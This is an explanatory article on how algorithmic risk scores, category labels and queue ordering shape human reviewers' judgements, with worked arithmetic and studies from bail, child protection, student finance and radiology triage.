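# How algorithmic categories shape what human reviewers perceive and decide

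## How an algorithm sorts cases before a person decides

Government agencies, hospitals, courts and employers often receive more cases than their staff can study closely, and many have an algorithm sort the cases first. A case is a single item that someone has to judge, such as a benefit claim, a report about a child, an X-ray, a job application or a defendant waiting for a bail decision. The reviewer is the person who examines the case and makes or proposes the decision.

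Reviewers usually make the final decision, but the algorithm's sorting can determine whether anyone opens a file, what the reviewer expects to find in it, and how much trouble she faces if she departs from the algorithm's output and turns out to be wrong. The sorting can improve or worsen her decisions, and the size of its effect varies widely between workplaces.

### From data to decision

An organisation first has to choose what to predict. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a company that wants software to pick out good job applicants and so has to define "good". If a good employee is one who is rarely late, the software will give lower scores to people who live far from work, and in some cities those are mostly poorer people. The definition creates this disadvantage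 before any data enter the system.

A Dutch system that ran from 2012 to 2023 illustrates the remaining steps. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, chose which students to check when they received a grant for living away from their parents. DUO used fixed rules to calculate a score from 0 to 180 from each student's type of education, age, and distance between their address and their parents'. It then sorted the scores into categories: 80 or more was very high risk, 60 to 79 high, 40 to 59 average, 20 to 39 low, 1 to 19 very low, and 0 "unknown". The top two categories counted as "high risk", and human analysts followed instructions that tied investigations to the category. DUO did not include ethnicity in the score, but the three facts it used led it to pick out students with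 a non-European migration background so often that the Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination.

Reviewers see an algorithm's category on a screen before they decide. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a child-protection tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. A statistical model estimated, mostly from the family's past contact with the service, the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The workers saw the result as a number from 1 to 20. The screen showed a number for each child in the household and displayed the highest most prominently. The estimated likelihood appeared in a corner: under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. It therefore rises by about 14 percentage points over the first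 fourteen steps and by 34 over the last five. The workers knew the steps were very uneven, but in their meetings they seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 number.

Designers also choose when reviewers see an algorithm's output. In the Colorado meetings, the team heard the full allegation before looking at the score. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists in German breast-cancer screening who could use AI software. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist, where the radiologist saw the tag before reading the images. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed nothing unless the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. An alert then marked the suspect region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

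### Score, category, rank and recommendation

People often say "the algorithm" when they mean one of four different outputs. A score is a number given to a case, usually an estimate of risk or suitability. A category is a range of scores that someone has grouped together. A rank is the case's place relative to the others in the pile, so the same score can put a claim first on a quiet day and fortieth on a busy one. A recommendation is an action that the system proposes, such as "investigate" or "release".

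An organisation can change one of these without changing the others. The mammography software that *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* tested gives each suspicious finding a score from 1 to 100. It marks a finding on the screen if the score is above a cut-off that the user sets, with 60 as the default. Raising the cut-off to 70 would remove marks without altering any scores. A number can also stand for a category instead of a quantity. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reproduces a California prison regulation that assigns people leaving prison a "risk number value" from 1 to 5. Values 1 and 2 mean low and moderate risk. Values 3, 4 and 5 all mean high risk and differ only in the type of offence, which is drug, property or violent respectively.

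The gap between a prediction and a recommendation is the easiest to overlook. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where a checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or facing a new arrest. Totals of 0 to 5 were labelled "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". Court officers told judges the level by telephone, but not the points. From June 2011, state law also recommended release without a money payment for anyone at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases fell into those two levels, but judges had previously granted such release in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4, rather than to all scores below 14. The predictions would have been the same with either cutoff. The cutoff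 of 14 was the legislature's policy choice about how lenient judges should be, and judges received it together with a risk assessment.

Albright places decision systems on a spectrum with four settings. In the first, a person decides with no algorithmic information. In the second, the person receives a prediction, and in the third, a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule dictates the outcome, such as when a spam filter removes a message before anyone sees it. A person reviews the algorithm's output only in the second and third settings. The Colorado social workers received only a prediction. Kentucky's judges also received only a prediction until 2011, when they began receiving a recommendation with it.

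However, one system can operate in more than one setting. If an office works through its cases from the highest score down and runs out of time, people review the highest-scoring cases and an automatic rule in effect handles the rest, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

### A thousand cases

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain the fault it is looking for. These 50 are the true cases. The share of true cases in a pile is its prevalence, which here is 5%. An algorithm sorts the claims into three categories fairly well.

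| Category | Cases | True cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Medium | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Low | 700 | 8 | about 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The agency's reviewers have time to read 200 claims. If they drew them at random, they would come across about 10 true cases. If they read the whole high category and a random half of the medium one, they would come across about 36, but would still leave 14 true cases unread, 6 in the medium category and 8 in the low one.

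A reviewer can read a true case and still fail to recognise it. Suppose she reviews the high category and flags 24 of the 30 true cases and 7 of the other 70. Her sensitivity, the share of true cases that she flags, is 80%. Her specificity, the share of the other cases that she leaves unflagged, is 90%. If she then starts flagging on weaker evidence, she might catch 27 of the true cases and wrongly flag 14 of the others, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. She has changed her operating point, the amount of evidence she requires before she flags a case, but she is no better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

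The share of her flags that are correct depends on prevalence. In the high category, at her first operating point, 24 of her 31 flags are correct, or about three in four. If she read the low category with the same sensitivity and specificity, she would flag about 6 of the 8 true cases and about 69 of the 692 others, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to bringing diagnostic tests to market, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A positive result is correct 82% of the time where half the people have the disease, and 19% of the time where 5% have it.

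Textbooks hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence varies, although *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that in practice prevalence can affect both indirectly. There is even less reason to assume they are stable for a human reviewer, who may start to demand more evidence when she knows she is reading cases from the low-prevalence group.

The reviewers' sensitivity also differs from that of the whole process. At 80% sensitivity, the agency's reviewers would flag about 29 of the 36 true cases they read, but there were 50 true cases in total, so the process catches 58%. A study of only the opened files would report 80%. A real agency also couldn't fill in the third column of the table, because it doesn't know the truth about claims that no one has read. Holstege and colleagues had data on 298,882 Dutch students from two years but knew the true outcome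 for only the 3,179 whom DUO had reviewed by hand.

### Three routes from sorting to decision

Sorting can affect a decision by selecting what reviewers examine, changing how a case looks to them, and changing the burden a decision places on them.

An algorithm can select cases without influencing what reviewers think. The 800 unread claims in the example would stay unread even if every reviewer distrusted the algorithm. Selection can also determine how many people read a case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one reader and those with a score of 10 went to two.

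The effect on perception is harder to isolate. Eisemann and colleagues recorded a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those in the alert group. The software tagged examinations as normal because they were unsuspicious, so they would probably have been quick to read anyway, though the tag may well have made radiologists look more briefly. In the alert group, the software could prompt a second look. A change in perception can also do good. Grimon and Mills infer from the notes of the Colorado meetings that the score turned social workers' attention towards information not included in it, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. When teams had access to the tool, the children whose cases they discussed later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in the control group.

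An algorithm's category can change a reviewer's decision without changing their opinion of the case, by changing how bad they consider each kind of error. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Let *a* be the loss from flagging a harmless case, *b* the loss from leaving a true case alone, and *p* the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the case is true. Flagging has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*a* and leaving the case alone has an expected loss of *pb*, so it is best to flag when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

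When the system recommends "investigate", a reviewer who ignores the recommendation and misses a true case faces an audit, a complaint or a headline on top of the ordinary harm. If this extra penalty is *d*, the threshold falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*), which is 5% when *d* equals 10. A reviewer who has read the file and puts the chance at 7% would have left the case alone before, but now she flags it. She has learned nothing new about the claim, and her private knowledge of it no longer affects the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why *d* might exist: institutions punish deviation, and people feel a loss more keenly when they measure it against a reference point, here the recommended action.

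Blame can also lead reviewers to follow a recommendation, because they may be blamed less for an error that agrees with it. Albright argues that Kentucky's judges could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a new offence, and estimates that the lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. To override the recommendation, a judge had only to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough, so if judges followed it to avoid a burden, that burden was blame rather than paperwork.

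The routes need different remedies. Training reviewers to think independently doesn't help if no one opens the file, and a better display does little for a reviewer who already disagrees with the category but is afraid to act on it.

### When it is reasonable to follow the score

A reviewer who changes her decision after seeing a category may be reasoning correctly. Suppose one of the 1,000 claims contains an odd invoice of a kind that is three times as common in true cases as in others. Without a category, the reviewer should raise her estimate of the chance that the claim is a true case from the overall 5% to about 14%. If she knows the claim is in the high category, she should start from 30% and arrive at about 56%. If it is in the low category, she should start from about 1% and end near 3%. With a threshold of 10%, she should therefore flag the file if she has no category, but not if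 she knows the same file is in the low category.

The calculation holds only if the algorithm's score did not already account for the invoice. If the invoice had already raised the score, a reviewer who adds it again counts the same evidence twice. This is a practical risk. In Colorado, workers could look up nearly everything that went into the score, and the new allegation was the main information they had that the model did not.

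Influence alone does not prove bias, so researchers need a standard for what the reviewer should have done. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the outcome as that standard. When the reviewer's first answer differs from the machine's advice and one of them is right, she can keep her answer or switch to the machine's, and either choice can be right or wrong. Only switching from a right answer to a wrong one counts as over-reliance. The method cannot detect reliance when she and the machine agreed from the start.

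Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. Even good advice is sometimes wrong, so a reviewer who is right to follow it will share some of its errors. They instead compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. She over-relies on the machine if she follows it more often than this ideal person would when she and the machine disagree. The comparison also separates two faults that a simple error count combines: following the machine too often or too rarely, and following it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Their standard is better for deciding whether a reviewer behaved unreasonably, but it is harder to apply because the researcher must know what she thought before she saw the advice. This is simple to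 record in an experiment but much harder to record in a busy office.

Three terms describe ways an algorithm's output can lead a reviewer to reason badly. Anchoring occurs when a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. A framing effect occurs when people decide differently because the same information is worded or presented differently. Automation bias occurs when people follow a machine's wrong output, or miss something it failed to report, though they would have judged better without it.

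Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any excessive reliance on automated output that discounts contrary information, and adds that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. A reviewer who moves her estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing a machine's mistaken 60% has shown anchoring. Under the narrower definition, she has also shown automation bias only if the change took her past the decision threshold and led to a wrong decision.

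## What a category label adds to a score

Suppose an agency scores claims from 0 to 100 and labels every claim at 60 or above "high risk". A claim at 61 gets the same label as one at 89 and a different label from one at 59. A reviewer who sees only the label can't tell whether a high-risk claim scored 61 or 89.

### What a cut-off removes

On average, a cut-off removes less information than this example suggests. If scores are spread evenly along the scale and the agency cuts it into *k* categories of equal width, 1/*k*² of the total variation is left inside the categories. Two categories preserve 75% of the variation, three preserve 89% and five preserve 96%. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories*, give a similar figure for eight evenly spaced values in two groups of four. The correlation between value and group is 0.873, so the group accounts for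 about 76% of the variation.

Categories exaggerate a one-point difference across a cut-off and hide large differences within a wide category. The Dutch student-finance agency's "very high" category, for example, ran from 80 to 180 points, about five times the width of the "high" category below it.

If the reviewer sees the score and knows the cut-offs, the label adds no facts about the case. It adds only someone's judgment that 60 is high. That judgment can help a newcomer who doesn't know whether 61 out of 100 should worry her. But Foroni and Rothbart (2011) point out in *Category Boundaries and Category Labels* that people usually assume whoever applies a label has expert knowledge, so she may treat "high" as evidence separate from the 61, even though the label is derived from the score.

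### The accentuation effect

Psychologists have tested how labels affect judgement by using tasks that have a right answer. Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. Some participants saw the letter A beside the four shorter lines and B beside the four longer ones. Others saw no letters, or letters in random order. Participants in the first group judged the longest A line and the shortest B line to differ more in length than the other participants did. This tendency to exaggerate the difference between things with different labels is called the accentuation effect.

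Krueger and Clement give the average estimates, which show how large the effect was.

| | Four shorter lines | Four longer lines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 17.48 cm | 21.23 cm | 3.75 cm |
| No letters or random letters | 17.76 cm | 22.20 cm | 4.44 cm |
| Orderly letters | 17.29 cm | 22.63 cm | 5.34 cm |

Everyone exaggerated the gap, and the orderly letters widened it by a further 0.9 cm, or about a fifth. With orderly letters, people's estimates were slightly more accurate for the shorter lines but less accurate for the longer ones.

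The theory also predicts that things with the same label will look more alike, as the claims at 61 and 89 might. The 1963 data don't support this prediction, although Macmillan's textbook figure *How Categorization Warps Perception* presents both effects as established for labelled lines. Krueger and Clement note that the differences people perceived within each group were no smaller with orderly letters than without, and Foroni and Rothbart conclude that the data support, at best, one form of exaggeration between groups.

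Later experiments did find that a shared category makes things seem more alike. Krueger and Clement asked 177 students at Brown University to estimate average temperatures in Providence, Rhode Island, for 48 days, four in each month. The students overestimated the differences between days in neighbouring months and underestimated those between days in the same month. In a second experiment, the whole effect came from estimates that drifted towards the monthly average. That drift is enough to exaggerate the difference between neighbouring months, because if people remember late August as more like the rest of August, and early September as more like the rest of September, they will imagine a sudden drop in temperature between the two.

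Foroni and Rothbart showed participants nine silhouettes of women, arranged from very thin to very heavy, and asked them to judge how similar pairs of silhouettes were and how much each woman weighed. For some participants, the researchers then divided the row into three groups and added labels such as "anorexic", "normal" and "obese". All participants then made the judgments again. The labels made silhouettes in the same group seem more similar and silhouettes in different groups seem less similar. Foroni and Rothbart remark that researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce both effects in one experiment. Labels that participants rated as stronger had larger effects. The first of the three experiments had 233 participants, all psychology students.

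The effect also depends on how well people know the scale. Corneille, Klein and colleagues (2002), in *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, repeated the line experiment with Belgians and Americans, who gave their estimates in inches or centimetres. The accentuation effect appeared again, but according to Foroni and Rothbart only when people used the unit that was unfamiliar to them. Many risk scores are unfamiliar in the same way. A reviewer in her first week, who doesn't know what 61 means, is probably more susceptible to the effect than a colleague who has seen thousands of scores and their outcomes, though none of these experiments tested reviewers.

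### How accentuation differs from anchoring and from sound inference

Anchoring and accentuation can move a judgement in opposite directions. If the cut-off of 60 worked as an anchor, it would pull the reviewer's estimates for the claims at 59 and 61 towards 60 and so closer together, whereas accentuation pushes them apart.

It is harder to separate accentuation from sensible use of a coarse signal. Suppose a reviewer closed a file an hour ago and remembers the score as about 62, but isn't sure. She does remember that the label was "high", which in her office covers 60 to 80. Let *m* be the score she remembers and *s*² the variance of her memory error, and let *c* be the average score in the category and *w*² the variance of scores within it. If both kinds of variation are roughly bell-shaped, her best estimate is

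(*w*²*m* + *s*²*c*) / (*w*² + *s*²).

If the category average is 70 and her memory is about as uncertain as the scores within the category are spread out, she should settle on 66. This moves her estimate towards the middle of the category, as accentuation theory predicts, but makes her more accurate over many cases. Krueger and Clement describe a model of memory, by Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan, that uses the same logic. In it, the less certain people are about an item, the more they rely on what is typical of its category.

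When a reviewer can see the score, *s* is zero and the label should have no weight in her estimate of the score. A clean test of distortion would show some reviewers the score alone and others the score with its label. The temperature study isn't such a test, because students who were unsure about 2 October had good reason to rely on what they knew about October. Foroni and Rothbart came closer, because their participants could see the silhouettes while judging them.

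### Categories that readers make for themselves

Reviewers may still think in categories when the label is hidden. Isaac and Schindler (2014), in *The Top-Ten Effect*, argue that people who read a ranked list mentally divide it at round numbers, into a top ten or a top 25, and exaggerate the difference between neighbours on either side of the division. A rise from 11th to 10th place seems to matter more than a rise from 10th to 9th. Their subjects were consumers, not reviewers judging claims or defendants.

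Foroni and Rothbart's experiment helps explain why a self-made category might have this effect. In one condition, participants wrote their own labels for the three groups of silhouettes. Their judgements still shifted, though they had little reason to think the labels reflected expert knowledge. Practice at sorting may have a similar effect without any labels. *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust across Different Assessment Tasks* (de Leeuw et al., 2016) describes learned categorical perception, in which people who have learned that two things belong together find them harder to tell apart.

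Office staff could form their own category around any number they use as a reference point, such as the 200 claims they have time to read. Child-protection caseworkers who ignored mid-range scores may also have been using a category that nobody had designed.

### The same risk as a number, a frequency or a word

Labels are harder to assess because a plain number is not a neutral way to express risk. Readers also react to the form of the number. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent case summaries of psychiatric patients to all 1,487 members of an American association of forensic psychiatrists, and 409 replied. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital, and whether the patient was a high, medium or low risk.

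The answer form alone changed the clinicians' estimates. Those whose form offered more small probabilities to choose from gave lower probabilities for the same patients. Those who answered in frequencies, such as 10 patients out of 100, gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in percentages, but they considered a patient with a given likelihood to be a higher risk. Slovic and colleagues also report that when they supplied the figure themselves, clinicians perceived much higher risk from "2 out of 10" than from "20%". The researchers suggest that a frequency makes people picture the patients who turn violent.

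Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating Violence Risk*, tested this explanation on 226 experienced clinical psychologists. If frightening images are the cause, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. Those who worked in forensic settings were indeed less willing to release the patient after reading the vivid version.

Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) compared numbers with labels in a study that Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises. The Static-99R is a widely used checklist for estimating how likely a man convicted of a sexual offence is to commit another. The researchers recruited 211 people who had reported for jury duty and gave each a description of one offender, with a score of either 1 or 6. They expressed the score as a category such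 as "high", as a risk relative to other sexual offenders, or as the percentage of similar men who reoffended. Participants rated how dangerous the offender was and how much supervision he needed on scales from 1 to 6.

When participants saw the category label, they rated the high scorer as a greater risk than the low scorer. Their ratings of the two differed only slightly with the relative risk and were nearly the same with the percentage. They also rated the high scorer as notably more dangerous with the label than with either statistic.

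The label made participants notice a real difference between two offenders that those who saw percentages ignored, so it did not necessarily inflate the danger. Nearly everyone in the study expected the offender to reoffend whatever the report contained, so a low percentage may have seemed unbelievable. The ratings can't show whether the label led people to the right level of concern, because there is no correct dangerousness rating to compare a "5 out of 6" with. Each of the six versions of the report also had only about 35 readers.

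*Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* (Lehmann, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a reader's perception of an offender's risk depended on the reader's personality as well as on the Static-99R risk level.

A written definition might make a label less vague while keeping the clarity of a word. In *Addressing racial bias in parole decisions*, Aelick, Blais and Babchishin (2026) tested a system of five standard levels with written definitions. In their preregistered study, 423 members of the Canadian public decided a mock parole case. People who saw the defined levels gave more accurate information about the offender's risk than people who saw the usual format, but they found the report harder to understand and felt less confident. They were no more or less likely to grant parole.

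### How professionals read the labels

Probation officers read risk reports far more often than jurors do, but professionals still don't agree on what the risk labels mean. Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues (2017), who developed new categories for the Static-99R, write that "low", "moderate" and "high" strongly influence decision-makers but that people interpret them differently across settings.

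McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, measured the disagreement among 309 American court staff. About four in five were probation officers, and most of the rest were judges or magistrates. Each read about a 15-year-old boy, arrested for the first time for simple assault, whom a risk tool had labelled low, moderate, high or very high risk. They estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. Later they gave estimates for an unspecified young person at each of the four levels.

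| Label | Average estimate for the boy | Average estimate for an unspecified young person |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% |
| High | 51% | 61% |
| Very high | 53–55% | 73% |

The staff placed "high" and "very high" 12 points apart when they saw all four labels together. When they saw only one label, the difference nearly disappeared. Reviewers normally see one label per case, so an extra category at the top of a scale may give them less information than its designers intended.

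Estimates also varied widely around the averages. For the boy labelled "low risk", they ran from 0% to 50%, and for the one labelled "high risk", from 0% to above 80%. The label accounted for 45% of the variation in estimates. Most of the staff worked with tools that gave them no percentages, so they had to supply their own.

The label had far less effect on what the staff would do with the boy. McPhee and colleagues added that he had broken his probation by testing positive for marijuana, and asked how likely the staff would be to send him to a residential facility. One step up in the label raised the staff's estimate of the chance of another crime by about 18.5 percentage points, and each of those points raised the likelihood of placement by about 0.19 points. Through its effect on that estimate, one step therefore raised the likelihood of placement by about 3.5 points, and the researchers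 found no significant direct link between label and placement. Few of the staff wanted to remove him from home for a failed drug test, so the label had little room to affect their decisions. The researchers had also excluded 221 people who failed at least one attention check, including 123 who missed the question about the risk label.

In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016) gave professionals numbers without verbal labels. The 200 participants were mostly prosecutors, public defenders and probation officers, but included 24 judges. They read summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that each offender would be rearrested within three years. They then saw the offender's score on a statistical scale, with the rearrest rate for that score, and estimated again.

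Participants left 55% of their estimates unchanged. In the four cases where the average estimate moved significantly, it moved towards the statistical rate, but only 15% to 39% of the way. The largest shift was for a drug offender. The average estimate for him fell from 64% to 50%, while the rate for his score was 26%. Showing the rates in a table rather than a graph made almost no difference, and neither did giving participants more detail about the scale. Ruback and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted their own expertise, or felt that the scale added nothing to the facts they had already read.

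The score influenced these professionals less than a label influenced Varela's jurors, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to experience alone. Ruback's participants formed an opinion before they saw the score, and they never saw a word such as "high". They were also volunteers, 21% of those who received the survey, and their answers affected no one. The effect can be larger in real decisions. In Kentucky, bail decisions changed abruptly at points on the scale where only the risk label changed.

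The finding that wording and format affect how large a risk seems carries over best, because Slovic and colleagues observed it in practising clinicians. The evidence for the accentuation effect comes from judgments of lines, temperatures and silhouettes, and the effect's size in those experiments is a poor guide to its size in a courtroom.

### When most people in the "high risk" group will not reoffend

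In the thousand-claim example, 70% of the claims in the high category were harmless. A court or a bank can easily have a "high risk" group like this, in which seven people in ten will not reoffend or default. The group's 30% rate is six times the overall rate of 5%, so the label is accurate if the reader takes "high" to mean well above average, but not if they take it to mean "more likely than not".

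"High" can also mean "high enough to act on", which can be far below "more likely than not". For *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 jurors from 14 real civil commitment hearings, in which the court decides whether to confine a sexual offender because he is likely to offend again. They found that 81.7% of the jurors considered a 15% chance enough to make him "likely to reoffend". Many of the laws don't define how high the chance must be, so the jurors were probably also expressing a view about when the state should confine someone. Under the expected-loss rule, confining someone at a 15% chance makes sense if you think a wrongful release is at least 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful confinement (85 divided by 15).

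For a juror like that, labeling a 30% group "high" does no harm, because she would also act if she saw the number. But the label misleads an official who acts only when she thinks the chance is above 40%. If she reads "high" as 61%, the average among McPhee's court staff, she will act against everyone in the group, though she would have acted against none of them had she seen the 30%.

Printing the group's rate beside the label would correct an official's reading of the word "high", but it would not show her how risk varies within the group. Suppose people who score 61 have an 18% chance of reoffending, people who score 89 have a 55% chance, and both are labelled "high". An official with a threshold of 40% should treat them differently, but she can't tell them apart if she sees only the label and the group's 30% rate.

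## Which cases are seen first, late or never

An algorithm that orders a queue affects results before any reviewer forms an opinion. In the thousand-claim example, reading 200 claims in category order instead of at random raised the number of true cases reached from about 10 to about 36. Of the 14 true cases left unread, 8 were in the low category. Separately, a case's place in a list may change how a reviewer judges it.

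### How waiting times diverge

Offices that eventually read every case still have to decide which to read first. An agency that reads 40 claims a day needs 25 working days to read 1,000, and the order determines how long each group waits.

| Group | Average wait, random order | Average wait, category order |
|---|---|---|
| High (100 claims) | 12.5 days | 1.3 days |
| Medium (200 claims) | 12.5 days | 5 days |
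| Low (700 claims) | 12.5 days | 16.3 days |
| All 1,000 claims | 12.5 days | 12.5 days |
| The 50 true cases | 12.5 days | 4.6 days |

The overall average wait stays the same because reordering the claims doesn't make anyone read faster. Reviewers reach the high and medium claims sooner only by reaching the low ones later. True cases benefit overall because most of them are near the front, but the 8 in the low category wait almost four days longer than they would in random order.

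In most offices new cases keep arriving, and each new high case goes ahead of low cases that have already waited for days. Queueing theory gives the effect on waiting times when there are two categories, cases arrive at random, and both categories take equally long to read on average. Let *r* be the share of their time that reviewers spend reading cases, and *h* the share they spend reading high cases. Low cases wait 1/(1 − *r*) times as long as high cases, and 1/(1 − *h*) times as long as they would if cases were read in order of arrival.

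If reviewers spend 30% of their time on high cases and 60% on low ones, a low case waits ten times as long as a high case and about 1.4 times as long as it would in order of arrival. If reviewers are busy 98% of the time instead of 90%, a low case waits 50 times as long as a high one. Once cases arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the backlog of low cases grows without limit, and some will never be read.

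### True cases at the back of the queue

When an algorithm misses a true case, it gives the case a low score, which puts it at the back of the review queue with the harmless ones. A reviewer could correct the mistake, but she reaches that case last.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, measured how quickly chest X-rays arrived at a Hamburg university hospital and how quickly radiologists reported them, then simulated 11,000 days of work, or about a million X-rays. Software looked for eight findings and moved each X-ray up the list according to the most urgent finding it detected. The most urgent of the eight was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The table gives the time from X-ray to report for patients with a pneumothorax.

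| Reading order | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 min | 890 min |
| Software's order | 35.6 min | 1,178 min |
| Software's order with a maximum wait | 38.5 min | 979 min |
| Order given by perfect detection | 30.3 min | 320 min |

The software more than halved the average time to report a pneumothorax, even though it missed 18% of them. The longest time rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. The faster reports delayed X-rays with none of the eight findings, whose average time rose from 80 to 114 minutes.

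The team first tried to shorten the longest waits by making the software more sensitive, so that it missed only 5% of pneumothoraces. But the longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes. This setting also raised the share of false alarms for pneumothorax from 5% to 20%, which probably put more harmless X-rays ahead of the few true cases the software still missed. However, each "longest" figure comes from a single X-ray, so chance may explain some of the difference between settings.

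Setting a maximum wait, after which any X-ray moved to the front of the list, worked better. This rule protects wrongly demoted cases without anyone having to identify them, and it added only about 3 minutes to the average for pneumothorax. But if the limit were very short, most X-rays would pass it and the list would return to order of arrival. The simulated radiologists also cleared their list once a day, but in an office with a permanent backlog, overdue cases could take up most of the reviewers' time.

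Someone also has to decide which findings move a case up the queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how hospitals in Greater Manchester made this choice for software that detects 124 kinds of abnormality. Their best rule would have moved up 95.87% of 1,282 X-rays from patients with lung cancer, leaving about 53 in the ordinary queue. All of these patients had abnormalities visible on the X-ray. The rule would also have moved up about a fifth of the X-rays from people without lung cancer.

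### Moving a case or only marking it

*Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of telling radiologists that software had detected a possible brain haemorrhage on a CT scan. The first was a pop-up on a second monitor, the second was a mark beside the scan in the worklist, and the third was a mark that staff used to move the scan up the list. The pop-up and the mark alone had no effect on waiting times. With reordering, scans that the software classified as positive waited about 12 minutes, and those it classified as negative waited about 15 and a half.

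The likely reason is that most of the delay came before anyone opened the scan. According to the team, quoted in Health Imaging, waiting made up more than 90% of the time to a report for routine scans and more than 60% for the most urgent ones. A pop-up shortens the wait only if a radiologist stops what she is doing and opens a different scan.

The three-and-a-half-minute difference probably overstates the benefit to patients with a suspected haemorrhage. Moving their scans forward delays the others, so the difference includes both the time gained for positive scans and the time lost for negative ones. The team also compared each method with earlier periods instead of assigning the methods at random.

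This kind of reordering can save far more time where routine scans wait longer. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, ran a haemorrhage detector for three months at Geisinger, an American health system. When it found a haemorrhage on a "routine" scan, the scan's priority changed to "stat", the most urgent level. According to *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review of the field, the median time to detection fell from 512 minutes to 19. The Texas radiologists in O'Neill's study opened even the negative scans within about 15 minutes, so reordering could save much less time there.

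### Faster reports and the rest of the process

A shorter wait for a reviewer helps only if the next steps also happen sooner. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary-care staff. On randomly chosen days, AI software moved abnormal X-rays up the list for immediate review. On the other days, radiologists had the software's findings, but the list kept its usual order.

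| Median time from X-ray | Usual order | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report changed by more than chance could explain. Many patients in the CT figures may have had their scan for other reasons, but even among those scanned within two weeks, the median wait was 8 days in both groups. The estimate for time to diagnosis is less certain because it is based on 558 patients with cancer, and it is compatible with anything from a 17% shorter wait to a 16% longer one.

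In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza blamed the steps after the report, such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment and a clinic slot. National guidance asks for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that soon. Saving 13 hours makes little difference if patients then wait days for the next step.

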